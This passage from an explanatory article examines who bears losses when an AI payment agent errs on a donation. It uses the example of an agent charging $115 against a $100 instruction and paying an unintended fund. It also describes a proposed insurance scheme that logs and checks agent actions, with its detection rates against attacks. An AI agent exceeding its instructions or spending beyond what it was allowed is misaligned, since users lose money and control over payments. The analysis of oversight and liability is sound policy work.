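Refunding the tip shouldn't affect the tax receipt for the gift, but refunding the gift does, because the user can't deduct money they got back and may have to report it as income if they deducted it in an earlier year. The receipt can also weaken the user's case in a dispute. If it says the fund has "exclusive legal control", the user can't easily rely on it for a deduction while arguing that the fund was only passing the money on.

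A user can lose a tax deduction if a payment goes to a donor-advised fund by mistake. From the 2026 tax year, section 170(p) of the Internal Revenue Code lets people who don't itemise deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple filing jointly, but it excludes gifts to donor-advised funds. The user would lose this small tax benefit even if the food bank received every dollar, and neither Regulation E nor Regulation Z treats that loss as a payment error.

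The user could also sue the agent's maker for breach of contract, negligence or a defective product. At a Consumer Bankers Association symposium in autumn 2025, participants doubted that many consumers would bring such claims over small losses. Suing is expensive, and the terms of most online tools require arbitration and restrict class actions. A regulator could act instead if the maker had misled users, for example by hiding that a platform was paying it.

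### Who should pay

Under Wells Fargo terms that took effect on 24 November 2026, if a customer uses a third-party AI tool to access an account, the bank may treat the tool's requests as if they came directly from the customer. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) adds that the bank can block some tools. The headline of PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) is more definite than the bank's wording, which is only that it "may" treat requests this way.

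The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated all actions by a customer's representative as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". It defined a representative as a person, so it was doubtful whether this covered software. The new terms are meant to remove that doubt. If a request actually came from the customer, the resulting transfer can't be unauthorised under Regulation E.

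But a contract can't remove rights that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives consumers, and the May agreement makes an exception for what the law prohibits. The terms cover the bank's online and mobile services, so they apply more clearly to an agent that logs in to the account than to one that uses a Wells Fargo card on a donation page.

A New York enforcement attorney took nearly the opposite position that month at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. The attorney said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That rule works well for the $15 tip if "Give $100" meant a charge of $100. It is harder to apply if the town has two food banks and the agent picked the wrong one, because the instruction allowed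 either. Somebody also has to prove what the instruction was, and a bank may see only what the agent spent. A signed mandate could supply part of that evidence.

Wagman would ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For the tip, that is probably the agent's maker, which could have programmed the agent to set tips to zero, or the platform, which chose the default. For the unclear name, the user could have been more specific, but the agent could just as easily have asked. For the fund's power to choose another charity, the platform could have named the fund clearly on the form. The answer can therefore differ for each of the three problems with one $115 payment, and working out all three could cost more than the loss. For small payments, a fixed rule would be better, such as requiring the agent's maker to refund anything above the amount the user stated.

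It is less clear who would write such a rule. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests private rules like those of the card networks, which would bind AI developers, sellers and banks. Wagman doubts that the industry can agree, because every company would prefer the loss to fall on another. But the card networks wrote the chip-card rule she holds up as a model, which is evidence against her view. They could impose that rule because banks and shops needed to accept cards, and nobody has that kind of power over AI companies yet. According to PYMNTS, the global banks that published principles in September 2026 warned about safety risks in agent purchases. Those principles can't make an AI company or a charitable fund pay, however.

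Official guidance offers little help. In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association reported that federal regulators and most states had issued no specific guidance on agents in consumer payments. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes Representative Bill Foster, who worried in June about whether the law was ready for an agent's payment that "goes off the rails". Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that federal banking agencies excluded such agents from their guidance during the year, while state attorneys general pressed Congress to do the opposite. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that by November, financial officials were discussing how a bank can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

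In Britain, companies have tried out agent payments in the FCA's testing programmes, but these programmes don't establish who pays for a mistake. British banks already have to reimburse many scam victims, even when the victims authorised the payment themselves, but those rules don't cover agents' mistakes that don't involve fraud. In the European Union, users could bear the loss if their agent ignored a payee-name warning.

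### Insurance against broken promises

A company that builds a giving agent on another company's model may not be able to recover its losses from the model's provider. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's business terms and Anthropic's commercial terms from 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. If the company pays $1,000 a year for the model, it could usually recover no more than $1,000, however many gifts went wrong.

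Hua and colleagues propose verifiable agent insurance, in which the agent's provider sets money aside before anything goes wrong:

1. The provider registers a promise as a rule that software can check, and deposits money in a program on a blockchain.
2. As the agent works, software records its actions and the user's approvals. It sends the user a signed hash of the record.
3. A user who finds a broken promise files a claim with a deposit, which discourages unfounded claims.
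4. The provider has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. If the record is missing or altered, the user wins.
5. If the verifier finds a violation, the program pays the user a fixed sum and returns the deposit.

The rules can limit each payment, the total over several payments and the list of permitted payees. The system would detect that the $115 charge broke a promise never to spend more than $100. It would also detect that a payment to the fund broke a promise to pay only the food bank, provided the record named the fund as payee. It can't check rules that need interpretation, such as the researchers' example, "never send money to people I don't like". A promise to support school-holiday meals would raise the same difficulty. The system records only what the agent does, so it wouldn't detect a fund sending the gift elsewhere weeks later.

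In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system caught 451 of 709 runs with violations (63.6%). It caught 79.8% after the researchers changed some of the agents' software to record approvals and other details as structured data. It raised false alarms in about 7% of runs without a violation.

The averages combine very different results. The system caught more than 90% of successful attacks, but the researchers had written its rules with those attacks in mind. On customer-service tasks, which are closer to a donor's instructions, it caught 16% to 19% of runs with violations at first and about 60% after the change. In one false alarm, a user had given his wife's email address in an ordinary sentence, but the system checked only a list of approved addresses. Similarly, a donor would need to add the food bank to the payee list, because the system wouldn't recognise a payee named only in a message.

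The researchers haven't worked out how large the payouts and deposits should be. A provider could also make its agent break a promise so that it could claim the deposit before any real user did. If the provider were honest, the payout would go to the user and the fund would keep the original gift. A user who still wanted to help the food bank could then donate the payout to it.
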